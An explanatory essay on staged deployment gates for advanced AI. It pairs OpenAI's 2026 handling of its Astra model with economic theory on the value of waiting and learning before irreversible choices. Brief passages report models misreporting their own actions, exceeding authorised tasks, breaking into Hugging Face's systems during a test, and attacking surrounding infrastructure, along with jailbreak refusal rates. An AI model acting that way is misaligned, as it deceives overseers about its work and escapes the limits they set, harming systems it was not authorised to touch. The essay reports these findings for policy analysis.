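# Deciding Later or Committing Now to Staged Deployment Gates for Advanced AI

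## The choice: act now, decide later, or fix the conditions in advance

A staged deployment gate is a condition that a developer or government sets in advance for scaling up a technology that may be dangerous. The developer may train the next system, or offer the current one to more people, only after tests have produced specified results and specified protections are in place. The usual alternative is to decide later, in the hope of knowing more by then. Economists have studied this choice for investments and large reforms. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have written gates for their own models.

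OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. This meant Astra might be able to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Such capabilities would help both people who repair software and people who break into it. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that the company would widen its testing, slow Astra's development and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI made these plans without knowing how capable Astra was. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company called its assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the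 model.

### Four policies for one model

OpenAI could have released Astra on schedule with the protections it already had and fixed problems as they turned up. The preliminary finding might have been wrong, and defenders would have had the model sooner. Pure cases of this policy are hard to find among the large developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, came nearest that month. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down. But a developer that makes this argument has accepted that safeguards matter to the decision.

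OpenAI could also have waited, with no rule for how the wait would end. It had done this in the summer of 2025 with a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the further tests, "We are not yet sure how long it will take us." Altman named areas to review but did not say what results would lead OpenAI to release the model or cancel it.

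A third policy is to stop. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat of extinction, calls for a moratorium on dangerous AI work that is lasting, global and enforceable. Many who want a halt would lift it once someone shows how to build such systems safely, so "unconditional" needs a gloss: no test result for any particular model brings the halt to an end. (Campaigners for a halt sometimes speak of closing the "gates" to superintelligence. They mean a wall. A gate in the sense used here has a stated way through.)

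By its own account, OpenAI applied a gate. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it committed to having adequate safeguards for any model at the Critical level, even during development and whatever the plans for release. Nearly sixteen months later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, that it had delayed parts of the model's training and release, and that the new safeguards were now sufficient. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days.

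To outsiders on 8 August, waiting and gating would have looked the same, since the model is held back either way. They differ in what ends the hold, which can also be hard to see. In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had misreported its own actions and gone beyond its authorised tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Although "bar" suggests a gate, the hold was at least partly a judgement made on the day, and to that extent a deferral, if nobody outside the company could have said beforehand which scores would fail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

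### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Leaving a decision open for later, with no rule fixed now for how to take it | Altman postpones a downloadable model and gives no new date |
| Gate | A condition, fixed in advance, that a developer must meet before the next stage of training or deployment may begin | No release of a Critical-level model until its safeguards suffice |
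| Capability threshold | A level of ability in an AI system, judged by tests, at which a gate applies | The model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon |
| Staged deployment | Release in steps, each to more users or with more access or ability than the last | Selected organisations get Astra first, paying ChatGPT users some days later |
| Safeguards | The measures a gate demands, such as misuse filters, monitoring or protection against theft of the model | A monitor halts an AI agent that strays outside its task |
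| Commitment | A restriction on one's later choices that is costly to break | A developer signs a contract that fines it for skipping a test |
| Irreversible | Impossible, or very costly, to undo once done | Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work |

Staged deployment does not necessarily include a gate. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and reach subscribers and outside developers "in the coming days". This timetable includes a gate only if problems the first users encounter could delay the wider release.

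Some releases are harder to reverse than others. Altman wrote of the downloadable model that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", which is about as final as anything in software. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back an attack that somebody has already built with it.

Commitments vary in strength too. A company can change a gate that it publishes on its own website. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May of that year and logs the changes in each. A company that breaks or rewrites a published rule loses some trust, and it may also face legal consequences. OpenAI (2026) has described how its practices align with a California statute on frontier AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

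### How a gate works inside a company

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. Someone has to test for X, decide how much of X is too much, specify Y, and judge whether Y is good enough.

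OpenAI's framework uses two kinds of test. Automated tests run on every model within the framework's scope, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores will count as a warning. Slower "deep dives" involve human experts or outside laboratories. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out.

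Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

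Hacking is convenient to test because an attack either runs or it doesn't, but chemical and biological weapons are much harder. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, novices get basic equipment and the AI model, a control group gets everything but the model, and researchers see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers can either have volunteers work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology. The quiz is much easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but a model that passes may or may not be one. Some developers therefore let the gate close when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, and accept that it will sometimes close too early.

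The threshold turns test results into a category. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" is for unprecedented dangers, and it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by a test score alone.

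OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for a model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, published by The Free Press Journal, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, while Astra was under test. OpenAI had set the condition for halting well before the model existed, but it seems to have worked out the required safeguards largely while testing the model.

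By September OpenAI had said that the safeguards must cover both people misusing the model and the model itself acting without authorisation. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. To test for unauthorised action, it drew on a cyber test in July, during which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new test gave a model the hardest tasks from that exercise and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

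The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but that wording does not settle whether 91.5% is enough, so the answer depends heavily on who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. A board committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse a decision. Anthropic gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which since April 2026 has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

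Gates can also apply before release, during training and internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it keeps to what people have authorised, before employees could use it in their own work. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages, with a safety review before each advance: research in sealed environments, use by staff, and use by outsiders.

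A gate resembles deferral in that the test, the threshold and the verdict all leave much to judgement, but a gate also fixes the default. If a company has learned nothing new by the planned release date, pure deferral lets it release or not as it likes, while a gate bars release until somebody has made the case that the safeguards are adequate and put their name to it.

### Who defers what

Two opposed camps both advise keeping options open. One would delay deployment, on the grounds that a developer can release a model later but may never be able to take back one it has released. The other would delay regulation. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means the right to make an investment without the obligation to do so. Rinehart argues that regulators can similarly act now or hold their authority in reserve until they understand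 the problem, and that a hasty rule gives up this flexibility. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave a regulatory void, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already relate to AI.

Both camps could have recommended patience with Astra, but one would have meant that OpenAI should delay releasing the model and the other that Congress should delay the bill. In August 2026, OpenAI had a deployment gate and the government did not. The White House was still working out a process for evaluating models before release, and Axios reported that companies did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

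The two kinds of deferral also affect each other. If a developer waits, legislators gain time, but the developer bears the delay. If legislators wait and the developer doesn't, they can still pass any law they like, but some laws may come too late to work, since no statute can recall published weights. Rinehart's argument is strongest when a new product's harms show up early and courts or agencies can still repair them, and it weakens as deployment gets harder to undo.

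Some writers accept delaying regulation if governments use the time to prepare. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate later. Bullock (2026) places this approach between "permissionless innovation", where the state mostly enforces existing law, and a precautionary regime in which developers must first prove their systems safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written from the side most worried about the technology, makes a related case that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it, and should admit that the trade-offs may sometimes weigh against using that ability.

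So each use of the word "deferral" needs to specify whether a developer is deferring deployment or a government is deferring a rule. Both cases raise two questions. Given that waiting has downsides, under what conditions does the option to decide later keep its value until it is used? And when would the same developer or government do better to commit in advance, even though it knows it will understand the technology better later?

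## What waiting is worth and how to calculate it

The modern calculation of what waiting is worth goes back to two 1974 papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows what it is worth intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. The authority could wait a year and still build the road, but it could not restore the forest after building it.

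The usual method was to replace every uncertain quantity with its average and build if the average benefits exceeded the average costs. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who cares only about the average result. The authority already knows that it will understand the forest better next year and could act on that knowledge if the trees were still standing, but the averages leave this out.

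According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the value of waiting matters only when there is uncertainty, the choice is hard to undo, and there is an opportunity to learn more. If there is nothing more to learn, delay only postpones the same decision under the same uncertainty.

Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the difference between two values of holding off. One is the value of holding off when the decision-maker will learn more before choosing again, and the other is the value of holding off when it will choose again knowing no more than it does today:

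quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

The decision-maker waits in both cases, so the difference measures the value of learning to someone who waits. Deciding whether to wait requires a separate calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has an AI system ready to deploy and can wait one period before releasing it. Release yields 100 if the system is safe and −300 if it is harmful, in arbitrary units. The chance of harm is 0.2, and nobody can undo a release. Waiting reduces whatever payoff follows by a tenth.

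| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, find out, release only if safe | 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) | 72 |
| Wait, find out nothing, release anyway | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Never release | | 0 |

The quasi-option value is 72 − 18 = 54. A developer that worked only with averages would compare 20 with 18 and release. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quasi-option value as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. Subtracting 54 from the 20 for releasing now gives −34, well below 18.

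A high quasi-option value doesn't by itself mean the developer should wait. If a safe system were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the quasi-option value would still be 54, because learning would still prevent the same harmful release. But releasing now would be worth 740 and waiting to learn only 720, so the developer should release now. Under Traeger's rule, which covers both cases, the developer should act now only if the net value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the base example, 20 is less than 54 + 18, so the developer should wait.

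Quasi-option value, the value of learning to someone who has waited, can't be negative, because one can always ignore what one learns. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist, Myrick Freeman, had concluded that it could be. Freeman had calculated the whole advantage of preserving land over developing it, which can be negative.

### What the 54 leaves out

The example does not depend on risk aversion, but an older literature used "option value" for a quantity that does. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) traces that quantity to a 1971 article by Cicchetti and Freeman and notes that it can be positive or negative. A developer that weighs a loss of 300 more heavily than an expected-value calculation does may have a reason to hold back in addition to the 54.

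Quasi-option value is more closely related to the value of information. If the developer could learn today whether the system was harmful, its prospects would improve from 20 to 80, so the information would be worth 60. Quasi-option value is what the same information is worth one period late, which is 0.9 × 60 = 54. In the decision as a whole, the prospect of learning next period is worth slightly less, 72 − 20 = 52, because releasing today is already worth 20. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value differs from this overall value of information, but that one always bounds the other. In this example, news that arrives next period can't help a developer that has already released, so it can't improve the best choice by more than it improves waiting.

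Delay without learning makes the developer worse off by 2, since it turns 20 into 18. Subtracting that 2 from the 54 gives 52 again, the net gain from being allowed to wait. This is the "option value" in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which compares a decision-maker who can act now or later with one who must act now or never. Fisher argued that option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Traeger, following a later correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they usually differ, and that they coincide when acting now and acting later without learning are both worth zero. Dixit and Pindyck's version is handier for deciding whether to wait, because waiting is better if the value is above zero. Quasi-option value is more useful for finding how much of the case for waiting rests on learning.

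### How sure must the developer be of learning?

In the example, the developer is certain to find out. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability *q* and otherwise releases at the end of the period without having learned anything. Waiting is then worth 18 + 54*q*, which is more than 20 when *q* exceeds 2/54, or about 4 percent.

The strong case for waiting in this example depends mostly on the assumption that delay reduces the payoff only slightly. If delaying one period halved the payoff, waiting would be worth 10 without learning and 40 with it, and the developer would need at least a one-in-three chance of learning whether release would cause harm to justify the wait. If delay removed more than three quarters of the payoff, releasing at once would be better even if the developer were certain to learn this by waiting. With the original reduction from delay and certain learning,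 releasing at once is also better when the chance of harm is below about 3 percent.

An imperfect test can still be worth waiting for. Suppose a test passes every safe system but also passes half of the harmful ones. Waiting for its result is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300) = 45. The quasi-option value drops by half, to 27, but waiting is still worth much more than releasing now.

Nobody has figures like these for a frontier model, and a developer that wanted to release could easily pick ones that favour release. The arithmetic can still show where two people disagree. One may think harm is unlikely, while the other thinks the tests will find nothing or that delay has large downsides, and each of these claims calls for different evidence.

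The example also assumes that a release is final. Suppose instead that release reveals any harm and the developer can then withdraw the system. Let *L* be the loss a harmful system causes before withdrawal. Releasing first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*L*, which exceeds 72 if *L* is under 40. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, because the information comes only from going ahead, and they agree that it strengthens the case for going ahead in part. For a model on the developer's own servers, a loss below 40 may be realistic if someone notices the harm quickly. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the loss is the full 300.

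### The investment threshold

Investors usually learn gradually rather than all at once at the end of a period. They watch an estimate rise and fall and have to decide when it is high enough to invest. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this problem for an irreversible investment. Their opening example is a government planning to dig a canal through Everglades National Park.

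Let *V* be the present value of the project's benefits if the investor goes ahead today, and *I* the cost, which the investor cannot recover. The investor knows today's *V*, but tomorrow's will differ by some random percentage. By waiting, the investor gives up income from the project but keeps the right to profit if *V* rises and to decline the project if it falls.

The investor therefore picks a trigger, *V\**, and invests when *V* first reaches it. The profit at that moment is *V\** − *I*. A higher trigger brings more profit, but later, and perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel showed that the right discount for this wait is (*V*/*V\**)^β, so the investor chooses the trigger that makes (*V\** − *I*) × (*V*/*V\**)^β as large as possible. The answer, which Dixit and Pindyck's book made standard, is:

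*V\** = *I* × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(μ/σ² − ½)² + 2*r*/σ²]

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate, μ is the average yearly growth of *V*, and σ² is the variance of that growth, which measures how widely it scatters. With an interest rate of 2 percent, no average growth and a variance of 0.02, which corresponds to typical yearly swings of about 14 percent, β is 2, and the investor should wait until the benefits are double the cost. When the benefits only equal the cost, investing would gain nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project costs.

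| Change from this case | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | |
| Variance rises to 0.04 | 2.62 | Bigger gains are possible, and the investor can still decline the losses |
| Variance rises to 0.10 | 4.27 | The same, more strongly |
| Interest rate rises to 5 percent | 1.56 | Later profits count for less |
| Benefits shrink by 5 percent a year on average | about 1.2 | The opportunity is fading |
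| Each year brings a 3 percent risk that *V* drops to zero for good | 1.56 | The opportunity may vanish, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate |

Faster growth of *V* raises the threshold, since an investor who waits will get more. These figures assume an investor who is indifferent to risk, and McDonald and Siegel warned that some of the effects can reverse for other investors. If the project's value rises and falls with the stock market, for example, more variance also makes investors demand a higher return, which can outweigh the gain from waiting. In the journal version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) value the option for risk-averse investors who spread their money widely, and still find that, with reasonable figures, they should sometimes wait until benefits are twice the costs.

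The factor of two does not carry over to the release of an AI model, because the investor in the formula can see the project's value without investing and loses at most the money put in. A developer may be unable to see some harms before people use the model, and other people may bear most of the loss. The formula does support a more modest conclusion, that a small expected gain is a poor reason to act at once when the choice is final and new information keeps arriving.

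### When delay also loses something for good

So far, the only loss from waiting has been time. But Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that since time runs in one direction, any loss is irreversible in a sense, including losses from delay. If an earlier release of a security model would have let a hospital repair a flaw before criminals found it, a later release can't make the stolen patient records private again.

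If a period's delay in the base example also causes an irreversible loss *D*, waiting and finding out is worth 72 − *D*. This is better than releasing now only if *D* is below 52, the net gain from being allowed to wait without this loss.

Climate economists have studied this conflict most closely. In their work, deferral usually means that a government delays a rule. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) explains that limiting emissions early makes power companies install scrubbers and manufacturers scrap working machines. That money is wasted if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait for more information. But greenhouse gases build up while the government waits, and they stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so there is also a reason to act before that information arrives.

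In Pindyck's basic model, the government should adopt the policy when its estimate of the damage from pollution reaches a trigger. The trigger is the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the policy, multiplied by the same β/(β − 1) as before. More uncertainty about future damage therefore means a longer wait. If the pollutant disappears more slowly, the trigger is lower and the government should act sooner.

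Rinehart makes the same kind of argument for holding back on AI regulation. In Pindyck's model, though, the argument for delay depends on the assumption that adopting a policy commits society to all of its later costs. If a legislature can repeal a rule next year and companies have spent little on complying with it, much less of the cost is sunk, and the argument is much weaker. A rule that made companies build expensive facilities with no other use would fit the model better.

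Theory alone doesn't settle which loss weighs more. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's result that the prospect of faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if a policy sinks no costs and the pollutant is permanent, but that the effect could go either way once some of the policy's costs are sunk. The numerical models that Ha-Duong (1998) reviews in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* disagree too. In William Nordhaus's model, allowing for uncertainty raised the best rate of emission cuts by about half. Kolstad's model, and another by Ulph and Ulph, mostly pointed to weaker cuts now if better information was coming. Peck and Teisberg found that it made little difference to the next few decades. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, describes the economic irreversibility as often the larger of the two.

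Ha-Duong then built his own small model, which works much like the release example. Governments either cut emissions at once or carry on almost as usual for two decades. In 2020 they learn whether climate damage is low or nearly eight times higher, with a one in ten chance that it is higher. They then cap carbon dioxide at either 450 or 550 parts per million. Cutting emissions early makes the lower cap much cheaper to meet.

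In the central case, an analyst who ignored the coming information would find that early cuts cost 0.51 percent of a year's world output more than delay. Allowing for learning shrank the gap to 0.26 percent, so the freedom to choose the lower ceiling later was worth about half of the apparent extra cost of acting early. Delay was still cheaper, and that freedom didn't change the decision in any of the ten cases Ha-Duong tried.

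Learning favoured early cuts in six of the ten cases and delay in the other four. Much depended on how fast the economy could adapt. In the central case, a major change to the energy system takes about 50 years. When Ha-Duong reduced this to 20 years, delay became the better choice, because governments that had waited could still change course in time. At 200 years, the option value of early cuts more than doubled.

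The method behind these numbers works for any pair of choices. It calculates how much new information would be worth after each choice, then subtracts one value from the other. In the base example, information is worth 54 after waiting and nothing after a final release. In Ha-Duong's central case, it is worth 2.89 percent of world output after early cuts and 2.64 percent after delay, a difference of only 0.25 percentage points. People who call a decision irreversible often consider only one of the two values.

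### One large step or two smaller ones

Real decisions are rarely all or nothing. Hanemann cautioned that some of his conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any level of development between none and full. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, however, reports that the tendency to hold back from irreversible choices while learning applies more widely than economists had recognised, though not to decision-makers who are very reluctant to accept less now for more later, or the reverse.

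*The Value of Flexibility in Sequencing Irreversible Investment* (Kort, Murto and Pawlina, 2005) describes a case in which greater uncertainty favors taking fewer steps. A firm can complete a project all at once or in two stages. Two stages cost more in total, but the firm can time each one separately and drop the second if the market turns bad. Investing all at once costs less, but the firm has to wait until the market is strong enough to justify the whole project.

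Kort and colleagues calculated the highest extra cost at which splitting is still worthwhile. If the first stage takes a share *a* of the total cost and brings in a share *g* of the revenue, the firm should split the project as long as doing so multiplies the cost by less than:

[*g* × (*g*/*a*)^(β−1) + (1 − *g*) × ((1 − *g*)/(1 − *a*))^(β−1)]^(1/(β−1))

β is the same quantity as in the investment threshold. Suppose half of the spending brings in three quarters of the revenue. With the 2 percent interest rate, no growth and a variance of 0.02, the firm should accept up to 25 percent of extra cost in order to split. If the variance rises to 0.10, it should accept only about 18 percent. So more uncertainty makes the single large investment more attractive.

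This is because the flexibility in this model consists largely of being able to time each stage separately. The first stage can start when the market is fairly good and the second when it is very good. In a calm market that grows slowly, those moments may be years apart, and a firm that waited to do everything together would miss a lot of income. In a volatile market, demand soon moves far from the level the firm had chosen, so timing each stage carefully gains it less. Kort and colleagues conclude that slow growth makes splitting the investment valuable, while uncertainty favours economies of scale.

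This result doesn't justify skipping a limited release. In the model, the market moves the same way whether or not the firm has entered it, so the firm earns revenue from the first stage but learns nothing from it about the second. The first stage also can't do any damage beyond what the firm spends on it. If a limited release of an AI model uncovers a fault that would have harmed millions of people in a full release, the formula leaves out that benefit. The result does count against adding stages only because the future is uncertain, when each stage costs money and the developer will learn nothing from any of them.

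## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the base example, waiting was worth 72, against 20 for releasing at once, because the developer learned whether its system was harmful just by letting a period pass. Developers can learn some things this way, as OpenAI did when it discovered how well Astra could hack before any customer had the model. Other harms appear only once people use the system. A developer that keeps its system in the laboratory until it knows about those harms will never learn about them, so waiting is worth only 18.

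Economists who have modelled the spread of AI disagree about delay largely because they assume different things about how information arrives. In most of their work, delay means deploying later. The last part of this section also covers whether a regulator can delay its rules.

### When news comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Their examples include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. After a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. These sectors would like to go back to the old technology, but some can't.

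Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at a constant yearly rate λ, so each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance μ that one is still to come. As long as nothing happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

A planner who wants the most output after subtracting damage should switch a sector to the new technology when:

gain from using it this year > μλ × chance of being unable to go back × loss if unable to go back

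The product μλ is the chance that the disaster strikes this year. The loss is all the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Over time, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows and μ falls, so every sector should eventually switch, starting with those with the least potential for damage.

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so when μ halves, the planner can accept sectors where the damage would be roughly twice as large. Acemoglu and Lensman call the path "typically" convex because the acceleration may start later if the new technology improves far faster than the old one.

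*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), the working-paper version, assigns numbers to the path. The chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also includes lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year.

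Full adoption then takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Their formula gives these values along the way:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors switched, 2.6 percent growth | Sectors switched, 3.8 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
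| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Oddly, the better technology should take longer to spread. Its adoption starts earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but then falls behind. This is partly because damage grows along with capability. Fast growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay matters little and permanent damage matters a great deal. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, growth almost offsets discounting. For a sector that can't go back, the present value of the losses is 500 times the current yearly net loss, compared with about 71 times in the slower case. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the growth and discount rates being nearly equal. It also depends on the assumption that damage after a disaster exceeds what the technology produces.

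Private firms would adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector. If the government doesn't know enough to set them, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. The government has to regulate early to delay deployment in this way.

The case for delay also depends on the assumption that news arrives at the same pace however many sectors use the technology. In the slower case, the chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over 18 years in which nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly for simplicity, but they also consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In the working paper's conclusion, they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up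 learning or add to the risk, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When news comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that the planner discovers the harm before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted AI in the first, so the planner learns nothing if nobody adopts it.

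Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below *b*/*d*. One who learns from use should adopt it everywhere if the chance of harm is below:

(1 + *v*)*b* / (*d* + *vb*)

Here *v* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and *v* at 0.9, the limit rises from 25 to 39 percent. A planner who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of harm expects a loss in the first period but should still adopt AI everywhere, because knowing in the second period whether AI is harmful is worth more than that loss.

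If adoption is permanent, learning works in both directions. With the same numbers, the planner should adopt AI everywhere at once only if the chance of harm is below 15 percent. Between 15 and about 29 percent, the planner should start with part of the economy. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent would have adopted AI everywhere with no prospect of learning, and now holds some of it back. Someone who puts it at 27 percent would not have adopted AI at all, and now tries it in a little under half of the economy. (Gans's formula puts the upper limit at 33 percent. Close to that figure, though, the trial loses more on average than it gains, so the planner would do better never to start.)

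Gans also analyzes the case that Acemoglu and Lensman assume and calls it "lab learning". The table compares each planner with one who cannot learn. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more.

| How news of harm arrives | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
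| With time, whatever the use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

When adoption is reversible and evidence about harm arrives over time whether or not AI is adopted, an optimist has no reason to wait, because they can adopt AI today and drop it if laboratory research finds harm. Waiting is clearly better only when adoption is permanent and the evidence will arrive without it. Even then, a pessimist's decision stays the same, because they would have held back anyway.

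Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about whether the pace of learning depends on use, and the answer differs from one harm to another. Gans argues that laboratory tests work when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and cites drugs and building codes as areas where testing before release is routine. Tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI, for example, may discourage students by making schoolwork harder to assess, but may eventually give them personal tuition. A laboratory test might detect the direct effect and miss the later one. By that standard, a developer can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability before releasing it, but much less about how the model will affect schools.

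Gans's case for speed is weaker when the possible damage is very large. In the reversible case, learning from use can raise the acceptable chance of harm by a factor of at most 1 + *v*, or 1.9 with these numbers. If the damage is 100 times the benefit, the acceptable chance rises from 1 percent to just under 2 percent. Gans mostly has in mind harms with precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument is much stronger for those.

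Gans adds that when one country adopts and learns by doing, others can learn from it by waiting. Each country therefore has a reason to let another go first, and together they may learn too little.

### A pilot in the base example

A developer that can learn only from use doesn't have to release its system to everyone at once. Suppose it releases the system to a tenth of its users now and to the rest one period later, if it has turned out to be safe. The first release is worth a tenth of 20, or 2, and the second is worth nine tenths of 72, or 64.8, for a total of 66.8.

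| Policy | If time alone reveals harm | If only use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 72 | 18 |
| Release to a tenth now, and to the rest once the answer is known | 66.8 | 66.8 |

The pilot wastes 5.2 if the developer would have learned the answer anyway, but it is worth 46.8 more than the next best policy if the developer would not have. A developer that doesn't know which case it is in should run the pilot unless it is more than about 90 percent sure of learning the answer without one.

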